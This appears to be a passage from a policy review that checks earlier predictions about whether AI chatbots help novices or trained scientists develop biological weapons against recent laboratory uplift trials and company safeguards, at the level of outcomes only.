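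"Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?", the paper on the MIT exercise, predicted that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The evidence so far has not borne this out. In a trial that supplied a laboratory, materials and the latest models of 2025, about one in 19 beginners completed the core tasks, a rate no higher than that of beginners without AI. The prediction was also about what would happen once scientists identified more dangerous agents, which no trial can test.

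Amodei forecast that AI would supply all the missing steps within two to three years (July 2025 to July 2026), assuming nobody added safeguards. The early date was wrong, because models in the Massachusetts trial in the summer of 2025 still gave beginners bad advice on essential steps. By mid-2026 models had corrected some of those mistakes, but no laboratory trial had tested them, so we can't say whether the later date was right. The absence of an attack doesn't refute the forecast, because Amodei was predicting what AI would be able to do, and companies did add safeguards.

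The strongest doubt that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) raised in 2019 was whether terrorists would have the expertise, and it has held up only in part. Planning and troubleshooting advice is now much easier to get than SIPRI assumed. Its doubts about the steps after design have held up better, because most beginners still failed at the practical work in 2025. None of these trials tested SIPRI's doubt that weapons aimed at particular groups were an urgent risk.

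Dunlap and Pauwels predicted in 2017 that automated laboratories would reduce the need for skill. The review describes AI-controlled robots that grow cells about as well as people do, so the technical part of the prediction was sound. No one has tested whether such equipment would let an untrained person do dangerous work.

**People with some training might gain the most.** Experts interviewed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2023 raised this possibility, and the evidence increasingly supports it. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists improved more than the students, though they also had a less restricted model. In a 2026 planning exercise with its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates did significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases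 of biology research that Anthropic disclosed that September, all involving users who were scientists. The main laboratory trials have tested beginners, so there is still little evidence on how much AI helps people with laboratory experience.
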